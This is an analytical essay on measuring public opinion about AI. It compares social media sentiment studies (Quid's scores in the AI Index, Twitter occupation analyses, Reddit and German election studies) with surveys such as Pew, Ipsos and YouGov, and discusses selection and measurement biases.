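Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that the statement and similar warnings did little to raise public interest. They are campaigners who want to mobilize people over AI, and they recommend talking about jobs and children instead of extinction. Their main evidence on attention is from Google Trends, which tracks how often people search for a phrase. Searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low despite the statement, an open letter calling for a pause in AI development, and an international summit at Bletchley Park. Searches for "AI regulation"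 were near zero until late August 2025, when the press reported on suicides linked to chatbots. In various polls, the share of people concerned about losing control of AI stayed around 60%.

Trippenbach and colleagues call search data a limited proxy, with good reason. Google Trends shows searches relative to the highest point on the chart, so a phrase can look flat because another phrase on the chart was far more popular. Someone who read about the statement and became worried might search for "is AI dangerous", or not search at all.

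They also asked 1,063 Americans in October 2025 which of 18 messages would make them most likely to act, for example by signing a petition. Messages about extinction came last. But respondents picked the most and least compelling of four messages at a time, so some theme had to come last even if all 18 messages were compelling. The ranking is useful for choosing a slogan, but it doesn't measure how many people are worried.

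The survey evidence from 2023 is mixed. Pew's measure of concern jumped between 2022 and 2023. News coverage may have caused much of the rise, but ChatGPT also came out in that interval, and many people tried it for themselves. The Existential Risk Observatory's surveys isolate the effect of the statement somewhat better, because one took place a month before it. A year later, the share who named AI as a possible cause of extinction was only 3 points higher, well within sampling error. By late 2024, YouGov's figure for concern about extinction had fallen. These results fit Trippenbach and colleagues' view that the warnings of 2023 had little lasting effect.

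Their broader claim, that there was no strong evidence of growing concern about existential risk, soon looked weaker. The Observatory's figure rose by 10 points between December 2025, a month after their paper came out, and August 2026. People who name a danger won't necessarily sign a petition about it, but the idea of existential risk had probably reached many more people. That may have taken years of repetition rather than one week of headlines.

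The warnings and resignations of September 2026 came after that August survey, so they can't have caused that rise. Trippenbach and colleagues' search data end in 2025, so they can't show what happened to public attention in September 2026. A researcher could find out by choosing a set of outlets beforehand and measuring what share of their articles each day, from the summer onward, were about AI and extinction. The number of web searches for several phrases, also chosen beforehand, would show whether people looked for more information.

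The count would then need to be paired with a survey. The Observatory's August result predates the warnings, so asking the same question again afterward would allow a comparison. If the news shaped opinion, the share of people who name AI should rise after the coverage did, and rise most among those who followed it. If the news reflected opinion, the share should have been growing before the articles appeared, as it was between December and August. If the number of articles jumped but the survey result didn't change, the coverage would show only what people were being told.

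Samples of 300 would be too small for this, because they could reliably detect only changes of about 8 points or more. Surveys of 1,500 people each could detect a change of 3 or 4 points. Questioning the same people each time, as Annenberg does, would be better still.

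## Social media scores and a poll in one report: the AI Index on 2023

Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) publishes the AI Index, a yearly collection of statistics about AI. The public opinion chapter of the *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024* contains a national survey and a sentiment score based on social media posts from the same year. The survey found far more worry than excitement about AI, while the posts were mostly positive.

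The survey is from Pew, which found that the share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38% to 52% in 2023. Another 36% were equally concerned and excited, and 10% were more excited than concerned.

The score comes from Quid, a social media analytics company. Its software labeled more than 7 million posts from 2023 about particular AI models (6.69 million in the chapter's appendix) and calculated each model's net sentiment by quarter. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, scored +42, +48, +51 and +44 in the four quarters. It was the most discussed model in every quarter, but its scores were not unusually high. All 29 scores in the chart are positive, and the lowest is +36, for Google's Gemini. The average for the last quarter, weighted by each model's share of the posts, was about +50.

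By the usual formula, a score of +44 means that 72% of non-neutral posts were positive and 28% were negative. The same formula gives Pew's answers a score of (10 − 52) ÷ (10 + 52) × 100, or −68.

| Source, 2023 | Positive | Negative | Net sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quid: posts about GPT-4, July–September | 75.5% of non-neutral posts | 24.5% | +51 |
| Quid: posts about GPT-4, October–December | 72% of non-neutral posts | 28% | +44 |
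| Ipsos: AI products and services, United States | 36% excited | 63% nervous | −27 |
| Pew: AI in daily life, United States | 10% more excited | 52% more concerned | −68 |

Pew published its figures in late August, and the GPT-4 score closest to that date is +51. The two differ by 119 points on a 200-point scale.

Stanford HAI introduces the posts as a way to assess public attitudes toward AI and doesn't comment on the contrast with Pew. However, all five findings it highlights at the start of the chapter come from surveys.

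### Differences in what was measured

Differences in who was posting don't explain the whole gap. Pew asked about AI in daily life, while people who post about GPT-4 are usually judging a product. According to Stanford HAI, people praised GPT-4 for its speed and accuracy and for making them more productive at tasks such as coding. A programmer could hold all of those opinions and still tell Pew that AI made her more concerned than excited.

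The Ipsos survey in the same chapter gives a rough idea of how much the question affects the result. In May and June 2023, Ipsos asked whether "products and services" that use AI made people excited, and separately whether they made people nervous. Among Americans, 36% said excited and 63% said nervous. That gives a net sentiment of −27, though this is an imperfect summary because people could agree with both statements. It is 41 points closer to the posts' net sentiment than Pew's −68, which closes about a third of the gap. The comparison is loose because Ipsos also questioned a different sample and offered no middle answer. Even when asked about products, Americans were more negative than positive, and their net sentiment was 78 points below that of the posts.

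The gap also depends on the formula, which drops the 36% of Pew's respondents who were equally concerned and excited. If we keep them in the denominator, Pew's figure is 10 − 52, or −42. The chapter doesn't specify whether Quid counts neutral posts in the total. If Quid does, −42 is the right figure to compare with +51, and the gap is 93 points instead of 119.

Two other measurement errors probably made the gap look smaller than it was. Stanford HAI attributes the negative posts about GPT-4 mainly to ChatGPT website crashes and to an open letter that urged AI laboratories to pause training powerful systems. People who complain that ChatGPT is down want to use it. Removing their complaints would raise GPT-4's score and move it further from Pew's poll result.

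The letter has more to do with concern about AI risk, but its opponents also posted about it. The chapter quotes a post by the AI researcher Andrew Ng, who called the proposed pause a "terrible idea". The post uses negative words to defend AI, so software that measures tone could easily count it as criticism of AI. The chapter doesn't show how Quid's software labeled it.

These errors make it hard to interpret a change in the score. If GPT-4's score had dropped by 10 points in one quarter, the cause might have been growing fear of AI or a month of server problems at OpenAI.

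### Differences in who was counted

Selection probably explains much of the rest of the gap, since only people who know about GPT-4 can post about it. In October and November 2023, University of Toronto researchers asked people in 21 countries whether they had heard of ChatGPT, the product through which most people encountered GPT-4. In the United States, 55% had and 39% had not. Fewer than half of those who had heard of it used it at least once a week, or about a quarter of all American respondents. These regular users probably wrote most of the posts about GPT-4, and people who use a product every week tend to like it. Pew's sample also included people who used ChatGPT less often or had never heard of it.

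The search terms narrowed the group further, because the total almost certainly covers only posts that name a listed model. Stanford HAI describes each model's share of attention as a share of all social media conversation about AI, but the listed models' shares add up to between 94% and 100% in every quarter. In the first quarter, GPT-4 and Stable Diffusion account for 99%, though many people must have been posting about AI in early 2023 without naming either. Someone who wrote only "AI is going to take my job" would not have been counted. This selection by topic favors people who follow product releases over people with a general worry about AI.

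Some of the posts didn't come from members of the public. The chapter's examples include a post from the technology news site VentureBeat and a sales pitch for compressed image-generation models. In the previous year's edition, Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2023* (2023), the most consistently popular model was AlphaCode, a programming system from Google's DeepMind. The report attributes this partly to positive press coverage. Among private individuals, people whose jobs involve AI may also post about it more than others do.

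Suppose Quid had measured exactly what Pew measured, and the whole gap came from differences in who posted. Pew found about one excited person for every five concerned people, while the GPT-4 posts had about three positive ones for every negative one. Excited people would have to write 16 times as many posts per person as concerned people to produce that gap, or only about five times as many if we start from the Ipsos figures. A fivefold difference is easy to believe, and a sixteenfold difference is possible, but in that case it is more likely that selection and measurement both contributed, and Quid's scores alone can't show how much each did.

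### No sign of the rise in concern

Even if the posts gave the wrong level of sentiment, they could still have reflected the change from 2022 to 2023. Pew's result fell from −43 to −68 on the net sentiment scale over that period.

Stanford HAI's 2023 edition includes Quid's scores for 2022, based on 2.74 million posts. Of the two products scored in both years, Stable Diffusion, which generates images from text, averaged about +44 each year, even though many artists were angry that such tools had been trained on their work. Copilot, a programming assistant, rose from an average of +25 to +66, but this is weak evidence because it accounted for no more than 1% of posts in any quarter of 2023. Still, neither product became less popular in the year when Pew recorded its largest increase in concern. ChatGPT scored +32 at the end of 2022, below every score GPT-4 got in 2023, so a reader comparing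 them would have thought that opinion was improving.

Survey results for 2023 were also mixed. Between late 2021 and mid-2023, the share of Americans who told Ipsos that AI products made them nervous rose from 52% to 63%, while the share who thought those products had more benefits than drawbacks rose from 35% to 37%. People may have been finding AI both more useful and more worrying, in which case posts about products would mostly reflect the usefulness.

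The 2022 scores also include a swing much too large to reflect public opinion about AI. Google's language model LaMDA scored +73 in the first quarter, with about 1% of the posts. In the second quarter, when a Google employee's claim that LaMDA was sentient became a major news story, its share of the posts jumped to 35% and its score dropped to −9. By the last quarter, its share had fallen below 1% and its score had risen to +44.

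The few people who discussed LaMDA early in the year were probably interested in language models. In the spring, many more people argued about whether a machine could have feelings and whether Google's employee had been fooled. Some early posters may have changed their minds, but the return to +44 suggests that the score changed mainly because different people were posting. Pew's measure of concern changed by one percentage point between 2021 and 2022.

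### Later editions of the AI Index

The 2023 edition said that social media posts could also be used to gauge public attitudes toward AI. Quid's announcement, *The 2023 AI Index Report Reveals Key Industry Trends* (2023), likewise described the posts as a way to understand "consumer/public attitude towards AI".

The public opinion chapters in the next two editions omit the social media section. Capstick (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025*, covered public opinion and the views of American policymakers. The chapter in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) lists six survey projects as its sources, including Pew's and Ipsos's. In its heading "Global Sentiment Toward AI", "sentiment" refers to survey answers.

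### Silence about a danger

A 2023 study by the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR) also drew conclusions from what people didn't post about. It analyzed 6.9 million social media posts and several years of online searches. According to Tech Newsday's *Canadians embrace AI but lack understanding of downsides* (2023), the study found that Canadians of all ages viewed AI positively, but that they often focused on entertaining uses, such as games and chatbots, and neglected problems such as bias.

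Surveys from the same year don't support the first conclusion. In the Ipsos survey, 37% of Canadians said AI products made them excited and 63% said nervous, almost exactly the same as in the United States. The figures in Research Co.'s *Half of Canadians Perceive Artificial Intelligence as a Threat* (2025) imply that in September 2023, a month after the news about CIFAR's study, 46% of Canadians regarded AI as a threat to humanity and 40% as an opportunity. By September 2025, 50% regarded it as a threat and 37% as an opportunity.

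The second conclusion is a little better supported. When the University of Toronto researchers asked Canadians which effects of AI concerned them, only 30% chose bias and discrimination. But 52% chose misuse of AI and 49% chose its effect on jobs, so many Canadians were aware of the downsides. Someone worried about losing her job to AI may still use a chatbot to plan a birthday party and post only about the party.

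### The same themes at different levels

Posts and surveys can also appear to agree when they have only been compared on subject matter. Kouloukoui, De Marcellis-Warin and Warin (2025), in *Balancing risks and benefits*, combined two surveys with about 7.5 million tweets from the same period. The surveys had 1,013 participants in 2018 and 1,000 in 2021. In the abstract, the three Montréal researchers report constant concern about several risks of AI:

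| Risk | Share concerned |
|---|---|
| Changes in people's work | 89% |
| Privacy | 87% |
| Cyberattacks | 87% |
| Less human contact in services | 86% |
| Job loss | 82% |

For the tweets, the abstract gives themes instead of percentages. Twitter "also highlighted" ethical concerns and the use of algorithms.

The two sources agree on themes, since people on Twitter and people in the survey both brought up dangers. Agreement on levels is a much harder test, because the share of people who worry about something would have to be similar in both. If only one tweet in a thousand mentioned job loss, there would still be 7,500 of them, more than enough for software to identify it as a theme. That would be true whether 82% of the public feared for jobs or 20% did, so finding the theme in the tweets is almost no help in deciding which number is right.

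Researchers also shape a survey's themes by writing the list of risks that respondents rate. When the same subjects appear on Twitter, that is good evidence that the list covers things people talk about. A subject that appears on Twitter but is not on the list, such as the ethics of algorithms, may deserve a question in the next survey.

Even two surveys can agree on themes and differ widely on levels. Pew asked Americans who were more concerned than excited about AI for their main reason. Stanford HAI reports that 19% named the loss of jobs, 16% surveillance, hacking and privacy, and 12% the lack of human connection. These themes are nearly the same as in the Montréal study, but the percentages are less than a quarter as high. Another 8% said that AI would become too powerful or outsmart people. Each of Pew's respondents gave only one main reason, which kept every percentage low, whereas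 someone who rates a list of risks can be concerned about all of them.

### Where the line falls between worried and not worried

The percentages in the Montréal study may also depend heavily on which answers count as concern. CIRANO, a research center in Montréal, surveyed 1,013 people in Quebec in April 2018. Nathalie de Marcellis-Warin worked on both projects, so this is probably the study's first survey. In the original results, published in *Baromètre CIRANO 2018* (de Marcellis-Warin and Peignier, 2018), 53% of respondents thought that many workers in Quebec could lose their jobs because of AI, and 17% thought that they would lose their own. Only 35% said they were worried about the development of AI and robots.

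The 82% figure for job loss is much higher than 53%. The abstract doesn't give a year for the 82%, so concern may have risen by 2021, but a different cutoff for agreement could also explain the gap. De Marcellis-Warin and Peignier reported people who "moderately" agreed with a statement separately from those who agreed more strongly. For the statement that AI would make companies more efficient, 42% agreed and another 34% moderately agreed, so an analyst could report either 42% or 76%. If 29% moderately agreed that many people would lose their jobs because of AI, including them would turn 53% into 82%.

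Figures for connected devices, such as smart watches, show a similar discrepancy. Kouloukoui and colleagues put acceptance of them at 23%. *Perception des risques au Québec* (de Marcellis-Warin and Peignier, 2021) reports that in CIRANO's August 2021 survey, which may or may not be Kouloukoui and colleagues' second survey, 70% of 1,003 Quebecers were in favor of using them. The full results, in *Baromètre CIRANO 2021* (de Marcellis-Warin and Peignier, 2021), count both very favorable and moderately favorable people as "favorable". The 23% might be only the very favorable ones.

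A cutoff can also change the overall message. CIRANO's press release *Quebecers are less worried about their own job* concluded from the 2018 survey that Quebecers were "more curious than worried" about AI. Seven years later, the Montréal study's abstract emphasized constant concern, though both descriptions may be based partly on the same 1,013 people.

The 2018 survey's definition of AI was also ambiguous. It described AI as a program or robot able to think for itself beyond its original programming, but its examples included smart watches and heating controlled by phone. Some respondents may have been thinking of machines with independent minds and others of everyday devices. Tweets complaining about "AI" can be just as ambiguous, but the mix of meanings may differ between tweets and survey answers.

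A proper comparison of levels would start with one narrow statement, such as "AI will cause many people in Quebec to lose their jobs". Researchers would estimate the share of Quebec Twitter users who agreed with it, counting each person once, and compare this with the share of survey respondents who agreed, using the same cutoff for agreement. They would also have to report how many users had expressed no view.

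### A score with no survey beside it

Many studies of social media and AI include no survey. Appiah and Htait (2025), in *AI in the Public Eye*, set out to evaluate public attitudes toward AI from 133,004 posts on Twitter, YouTube and Reddit, dated 2017 to 2024. They trained a language model called RoBERTa to sort the posts by sentiment and used three other techniques to find out what people were discussing, but they list no survey among their methods.

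The AI Index includes a survey that found the opposite of Quid's scores, a few pages before the scores themselves, so readers can see the disagreement. They can't tell from a percentage based on Appiah and Htait's posts alone whether a survey would disagree with it.

Combining eight years and three platforms is also a problem because the public probably had different things in mind when it discussed AI in 2017 and in 2024. One overall percentage also gives the most weight to the years and platforms with the most posts. Suppose 30% of posts on one platform and 50% on another were negative every year. If the first platform supplied three quarters of the posts in 2020 and one quarter in 2024, the combined share of negative posts would rise from 35% to 45%.

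Separate scores for each platform and year would remove this problem. Researchers could then compare the scores for 2021 to 2024 with Pew's four results from those years. Four points are too few to establish that a score tracks opinion, but they would show whether it failed to reflect the jump in 2023, as the scores for Stable Diffusion and Copilot did.

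## Who posts about AI: the studies of occupations and experts on Twitter

The AI Index reported the tone of millions of posts about AI models but not who wrote them. Miyazaki, Murayama and colleagues (2023), in *Public Perception of Generative AI on Twitter*, used profiles to infer the occupations of people who wrote such posts. Their data end in March 2023, so the results predate large changes in who posts on Twitter.

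The researchers searched English tweets from January 2019 onward for the names of generative AI tools, such as ChatGPT and the image generator Midjourney, and left out retweets. They found 5.1 million tweets from about 1.5 million users, but many were not about the tools. "Copilot", for example, can mean a programming assistant or an aircraft's second pilot, and only about a third of the tweets with that word remained after the researchers filtered out irrelevant matches.

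They also ran a bot detector on the 127,547 users who had posted more than five of the tweets, and dropped 13,315 of them as probably automated. These accounts made up about 1% of all users in the collection but had written 17% of the tweets. After all filtering, 3.1 million tweets from 1.1 million users remained.

To infer occupations, Miyazaki and colleagues looked for job titles in the short descriptions that users write about themselves. They kept the 30 titles that came up most often, including data scientist, lawyer, teacher and YouTuber. An occupation can be common among people who tweet about AI just because it is common on Twitter, so they compared the AI tweets with a random sample of all English tweets:

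relative presence = occupation's share of users tweeting about AI tools ÷ occupation's share of users in the random sample

If lawyers are 2% of the first group and 1% of the second, their relative presence is 2. Only streamers, who broadcast live video, had a relative presence below 1. Miyazaki and colleagues concluded that interest in generative AI had spread well beyond technology jobs.

But each set of shares has to add up to 100%, so if nearly all of the 30 occupations were over-represented, users with none of those titles in their profiles were almost certainly under-represented. People who list their job in their profile may use Twitter partly for work, which could make them more likely to post about a new work tool, whatever their job is.

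The baseline is also biased, because a random sample of tweets is more likely to include people who tweet very often. Occupations whose members tweet a lot therefore look larger in the baseline, which lowers their relative presence. This may help explain the streamers' low score.

### Lawyers, illustrators and cryptocurrency

A language model rated the tone of each tweet from −1 to +1. Miyazaki and colleagues averaged the ratings for each user before averaging across users, so someone with 500 tweets counted no more than someone with one. They also compared the tone of each occupation's tweets about AI tools with that occupation's usual tone on Twitter.

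Most occupations were more positive about AI tools than about other things. Product managers, data scientists and lawyers were among the most positive. Illustrators were the most negative by a wide margin, mainly because companies had trained image generators on artists' work without consent. Search terms therefore affect the score by changing whose tweets are counted. Designers and photographers, for example, were especially interested in image generators, so a search for "Midjourney" will find more of them than a search for "GPT-4".

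People in occupations with more exposure to AI tended to post more positively about it. The correlation was 0.71 on one measure of exposure, but it fell to 0.47 without illustrators and was only 0.26 on another measure. The p-values imply that the comparison included only about 16 occupations. Miyazaki and colleagues suggest that familiarity may reduce fear. Selection could produce the same pattern, since people who fear that AI will replace them may not want to say so under a profile that names their profession.

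Many of the tweets had little to do with hopes or fears about AI. The researchers extracted 93,623 prompts from ChatGPT screenshots that users had shared. Rap lyrics, poems and translations were among the most common subjects. The accompanying tweets were mostly positive, but a positive tweet about a chatbot's poem doesn't show whether the person who posted it is worried about AI.

Miyazaki and colleagues also found that the average tone of tweets with the hashtags #AI and #ArtificialIntelligence became more positive in early 2023. When they separated these tweets by topic, only the ones about cryptocurrency had become sharply more positive. People promoting cryptocurrency seem to have been adding #AI to their tweets to get attention. Pew's measure of concern jumped between 2022 and 2023, so an analyst who used the hashtags to follow public opinion would have wrongly concluded that people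 were becoming more positive about AI.

The paper nevertheless concludes that "general public sentiment toward generative AI is mostly positive". Its evidence supports the narrower claim that people who named AI tools in English tweets mostly wrote about them in a positive tone.

### Experts and "lay" users in 2017

An older study, *Tweeting AI* (Manikonda and Kambhampati, 2017), compared experts with general users. The general users were 33,000 people who had used one of four hashtags, such as #ai or #bigdata, in February 2017. To find experts, the researchers chose 100 by hand and searched the accounts that those people followed. They kept users whose profiles contained AI vocabulary and no words associated with business, politics or the news media, which gave them 9,851 experts.

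The paper's subtitle calls the general users "lay", but the most common occupations in their profiles were manager, entrepreneur and consultant, and developer and engineer were also in the top ten. People who tag their posts #bigdata don't represent the public well.

Manikonda and Kambhampati measured emotion by counting positive and negative words, and concluded that experts were more negative about AI than general users. The experts did score higher for negative words (0.60 compared with 0.25), but they also scored much higher for positive words (3.25 compared with 0.82). The net sentiment formula gives +69 for the experts and +54 for the general users, so by this measure the experts were more positive.

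General users tweeted most often about how automation would affect the future (37% of their AI tweets), while experts tweeted most often about the technical side of AI systems (25%). A combined score would therefore mix worries about automation with technical discussion, in proportions that depend on how much each group tweeted that month.

*Winning and losing with Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found that Twitter users in jobs requiring more mathematics were more positive about ChatGPT. People in programming jobs joined the discussion early, and people in jobs that involve a lot of writing joined late. The average tone could therefore have changed as people from other occupations joined, even if nobody changed their mind.

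Scientists were among the most positive groups in Miyazaki and colleagues' data. But in *Opportunities and Challenges of Integrating ChatGPT in Education* (2025), which covers posts about ChatGPT in schools and universities, people in scientific occupations had the highest share of negative posts, at 17%. The paper suggests they may have been worried about cheating. If so, scientists can like a tool for their own work but dislike its effect on their students' work, so an analyst can't tell which opinion a user will post just from knowing that the user is a scientist.

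### From all adults to a few frequent posters

In a Pew Research Center survey of 5,511 American adults from January to June 2026, only 18% said they ever use X, down from 21% in 2025 and 23% in 2021. Use is more common among adults under 30 (31%) than among those 65 and older (7%), and among people with incomes of at least $100,000 (24%) than among those with less than $30,000 (14%).

X use is more common among American men (23%) than women (14%). If there are equal numbers of men and women in the population, about 62% of American X users are men. In 2013 men made up half of American users, according to *The Digital Divide among Twitter Users and its Implications for Social Research* (Blank, 2016). Blank judged Twitter data unsuitable for measuring the attitudes of large populations, because Twitter's users were younger and wealthier than other people.

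Most Twitter users write very little. Search Engine Journal's *10% of Twitter Users are Creating 80% of Tweets* reported on a survey of 2,791 adult users, in which 10% of them wrote 80% of the tweets. Pew Research Center's *How U.S. adults on Twitter use the site* (2023) later found that 20% of users had written 98% of the tweets since Elon Musk bought the company in October 2022. If that still holds, fewer than 4% of American adults write almost everything that American adults post on X.

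This concentration would matter little if frequent posters thought like everyone else. Pew Research Center (2019) found only modest differences in many attitudes between frequent and infrequent tweeters, although the frequent ones tweeted more about politics. But the two groups could still differ on AI, and a small group can change its habits quickly.

The types of posts an analyst counts can also change the sample. In the 2023 analysis, half of all tweets from Democrats were retweets, while 61% of tweets from Republicans were replies. A study that excludes retweets, as Miyazaki and colleagues' did, therefore discards about half of the Democrats' tweets. Excluding retweets is reasonable because they contain none of the user's own words, but it also changes the political balance of the data.

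### Choosing a subject

The people who post about a subject can differ greatly from the platform's users as a whole. Twitter's users are young, but Pew Research Center's *Politics on Twitter* (2022) found that people aged 50 and older wrote 78% of political tweets from American adults. Posts about an AI bill in Congress may therefore come from older users than posts about a new image generator.

Pokhriyal, Valentino and Vosoughi (2023) estimated this kind of topic self-selection for gun control in *Quantifying participation biases on social media*, using about 3 million tweets and eight questions from national polls in 2019. They worked backward from the opinions in the tweets rather than guessing each user's party.

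In one of the polls, 86% of Democratic men and 92% of Democratic women thought it was more important to control gun violence than to protect gun rights. Among Republicans, 20% of men and 26% of women agreed. If half of the people tweeting about guns favor control, we can ask what mix of these groups would produce that result. A simplified version with two groups, using the average of men and women in each party, is:

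0.89 × Democratic share + 0.23 × Republican share = 0.50

The two shares must add up to 1, so the Democratic share is 0.27 ÷ 0.66, or 41%. Pokhriyal and colleagues' full model uses all eight questions and allows for errors in the polls and in the labeling of tweets. It also estimated that 41% of people tweeting about guns were Democrats and 59% were Republicans, although Twitter's users as a whole were 60% Democratic and 35% Republican. It estimated that 53% of people tweeting about guns were men, compared with half of all Twitter users.

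The method assumes that Democrats who tweet about guns have the same opinions as Democrats in general, and likewise for Republicans, which may be wrong. Suppose instead that Twitter users' likelihood of tweeting about guns depended on their opinion and not their party, and that supporters of gun rights were about 1.8 times as likely to tweet as supporters of gun control. Among the people tweeting, about half would again favor control, but about 53% would be Democrats. The simplified equation would still give 41%.

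Pokhriyal and colleagues offer some outside support for their estimate. A separate tool that inferred gender from users' profiles also found more men than women. In a 2019 Pew poll, Republicans were 3.4 times as likely as Democrats to say they often or sometimes visited websites about guns. Pokhriyal and colleagues say the results need more checking. The tweets suggest that the people who posted about guns were unusual in some way, but it's less certain whether they were unusual in party or in opinion.

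This uncertainty matters for AI because party is a weak guide to concern about it. YouGov found a 17-point gap between liberals and conservatives in concern about AI causing extinction. With that gap, the share who are concerned would be only about 7 points lower in a group that is 70% conservative than in one that is 70% liberal. But if concerned people were three times as likely to post as unconcerned people with the same politics, a sample of people who post could overstate the share who are concerned by 25 points.

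### Opinions that people keep to themselves

People may also stay silent because they believe their opinion is in the minority. According to the political scientist Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann's "spiral of silence" theory, this silence makes their side look even smaller, which discourages others who agree with them from speaking up.

*Mapping the Spiral of Silence* (Zhao, Yang and Bernstein, 2026) surveyed members of 12 political forums on Reddit, because researchers can't study unspoken opinions by collecting posts. The researchers used a language model to suggest controversial topics, such as abortion rights and affirmative action, and had forum members check that the topics were acceptable there. Participants then chose the view they agreed with, estimated how many other members shared it, and rated how likely they would be to post it.

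When participants thought most members agreed with them, they said they were likely to post their view 47.2% of the time, compared with 27.9% when they thought they were in the minority. In a forum split 60 to 40 where everyone knows which side is larger, those rates would produce posts split about 72 to 28.

The forum r/politics shows a distortion of about this size. Zhao and colleagues found that 58.6% of its active members were liberal, but 74.4% of the content shared there had a liberal slant. At the rates from the survey, silence alone would raise a liberal share of 58.6% to about 71%. That doesn't prove silence was the cause, because the content consisted of links to news articles, and liberal members may have posted more of them.

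The survey was small, with 439 answers from 58 people, and it asked what people would do rather than recording what they did. Participants were more willing to share minority views in forums they considered diverse, and less willing in forums where moderators removed more posts. The difference between 47.2% and 27.9% may therefore not apply elsewhere, but it is plausible that people also withhold minority views about AI. A worried person may keep quiet in a forum for AI enthusiasts, while someone who enjoys image generators may keep quiet among illustrators. Their silence would make members of the first forum look less worried than they are, and members of the second look more worried.

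A minority can also be more vocal than the majority. Gaisbauer, Pournaki and colleagues (2020), in *Ideological differences in engagement in public debate on Twitter*, studied German tweets around the 2019 state election in Saxony. They grouped users by whom they retweeted. The larger group mostly retweeted left-leaning politicians, activists and media accounts, and the smaller one mostly retweeted politicians from right-wing and far-right parties. They then counted how often each group replied to tweets by politicians, journalists and other prominent accounts.

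| Saxon election, 2019 | Larger, left-leaning group | Smaller, right-leaning group |
|---|---|---|
| Share of users in the retweet network | 64.5% | 23.1% |
| Share of the group's users who joined the replies | 22.4% | 48.2% |
| Share of direct replies to prominent accounts | 36.0% | 35.0% |

Among the users who retweeted, the left-leaning group outnumbered the other group by almost three to one, but the two groups were tied in the replies. The researchers couldn't place the users who wrote about a fifth of the direct replies in a group, but the pattern was similar after riots in Leipzig on New Year's Eve a few months later.

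Members of the right-leaning group mostly replied to people outside it, so they were not avoiding disagreement. Noelle-Neumann's theory allows for a "hard core" who speak up even when outnumbered. The setting may also matter, since arguing under a politician's tweet probably carries less social risk than contradicting other members of a forum you belong to. An analyst therefore can't assume that a minority view about AI is under-represented in posts, because a small group determined to warn about extinction, or to mock such warnings, could write half of the replies.

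### A platform that keeps changing

An analyst who had measured all of these biases would need to measure them again, because Twitter has changed so much. In the 2023 Pew analysis, 60% of adults who had used Twitter in the past year said they had recently taken a break from it. Users who were most active before Musk bought Twitter posted about 25% less often in the months after the purchase.

The political balance of posting changed even more. *Shifts in U.S. Social Media Use, 2020–2024* (Törnberg, 2025) used two large national election surveys that asked people whom they voted for and how often they posted about politics. In 2020, Democratic voters wrote more of the political posts on Twitter, by about 45 percentage points. By 2024, Republican voters had a modest lead. The size of the swing, about 50 points, depends on how Törnberg converted answers such as "multiple times per day" into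 numbers of posts.

X's users still leaned slightly Democratic in 2024. Many Democrats still visited X but posted much less, so a count of accounts or visitors would have missed most of the change. On both Facebook and X, the people who felt most strongly for one party and against the other posted the most. Some Democrats also moved to smaller platforms, including Bluesky, which researchers have begun to study (*Group dynamics of engagement with AI topics on Bluesky*, 2026). However, Pew Research Center's *Americans' Social Media Use 2025* (2025) found that only 4% of American adults used Bluesky.

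Collecting the data has also become harder. Miyazaki and colleagues got their tweets through a service that Twitter ran for academics, and their collection ends on March 26, 2023. Tech Policy Press' *What Are the Politics of a Platform* reports that a study of the political slant of news on Twitter ended the next month because the company cut off this kind of access, and that there was no known comparable follow-up.

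Pew Research Center (2026) studied posts by 30 federal government accounts, using a commercial service that copies posts from the website. Older posts from four of the accounts were unavailable, and the State Department removed posts from previous administrations shortly after Pew collected them. The ability to collect old posts, one of the main advantages of social media over surveys, therefore depends on the platform and on what its users have deleted.

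The company can also change which posts people see. Platforms rank posts partly by how much reaction they are likely to get, and *What a New Study Reveals About the 'Production-Consumption Gap' on Social Media* (Iyer, 2025) points out that posts favored in this way may not represent users' views. If a new ranking system shows people more frightening posts about AI, more of them may reply, which would change the volume and tone of posts before anyone's opinion changed.

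Researchers outside a platform often need volunteers to study how it ranks posts, which again introduces selection bias. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), 53% of the 806 participants were aged 18 to 34, compared with 33% of Twitter users in a national election survey.

Automated accounts add posts that don't come from members of the public. *How Twitter data sampling biases U.S. voter behavior characterizations* compared likely voters with random samples of accounts during the 2018 midterm elections. Some accounts posted so much political content that they drowned out most voters, and these hyperactive accounts were more likely to behave suspiciously. Counting each account once reduces the influence of hyperactive accounts, but it doesn't help if one operator runs many accounts.

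Bot detectors make mistakes too. The one Miyazaki and colleagues used flagged 10% of the frequent posters in their collection of tweets about AI tools. At the same threshold, it flagged 31% of those in their other data, which combined random tweets with tweets containing AI hashtags. Some flagged accounts may have belonged to unusually enthusiastic people, so removing them could also remove real opinions.

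Posts written by AI make it even harder to tell human opinion from automated content. Requests for ChatGPT to write a tweet were already among the ten most common subjects in the screenshots from early 2023. Someone who publishes a chatbot's post under their own name may sincerely agree with it, but its tone is partly the chatbot's. A check for automated accounts could miss such a post because the account belongs to a real person.

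### Linking survey answers to accounts

Researchers can observe selection directly if they know both what people think and what they post. They survey a probability sample of adults about AI, including people who don't use social media. They then ask those who use X for their account names and permission to collect their posts, and compare the survey answers of people who post about AI with everyone else's.

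Such a comparison would provide real posting rates to replace the invented ones in the earlier examples, and an estimate of the data defect correlation. It would also help separate selection from labeling errors. If a person says in the survey that she is very worried about AI, but software labels all her posts positive, the software may have misread them, or she may post only about the parts of AI she likes. Reading her posts would usually show which explanation is right.

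Pew has used this design to study Twitter in general. For its 2023 analysis, it had 1,002 panel members with valid accounts. Of these, 639 had public accounts and tweeted at least once in a little over 15 months.

Another option is to link accounts to voter records. Shugars (2026) describes a panel of 1.6 million Twitter users whom researchers matched to American voting records by name and location. They accepted a match only if exactly one registered voter in that place had that name. This produces a far larger sample without requiring anyone to answer a survey. But it leaves out people who use pseudonyms, share a common name or aren't registered to vote, and voter records don't show whether someone is worried about AI. In *Using Administrative Records and Survey Data to Construct Samples of Tweeters*, Hughes, McCabe and colleagues (2021) compared the two designs and found that the resulting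 samples differed demographically but behaved similarly on Twitter.

*Who Consents to Sharing Their Tweets With Researchers* (2026) examines another possible source of selection, which is that some people refuse when pollsters ask for permission to use their tweets. People who distrust technology companies may be both more worried about AI and less willing to share an account name. Pollsters can check whether the people who refuse answered the survey's questions about AI differently from those who agree, which an analyst who has only posts can't do.

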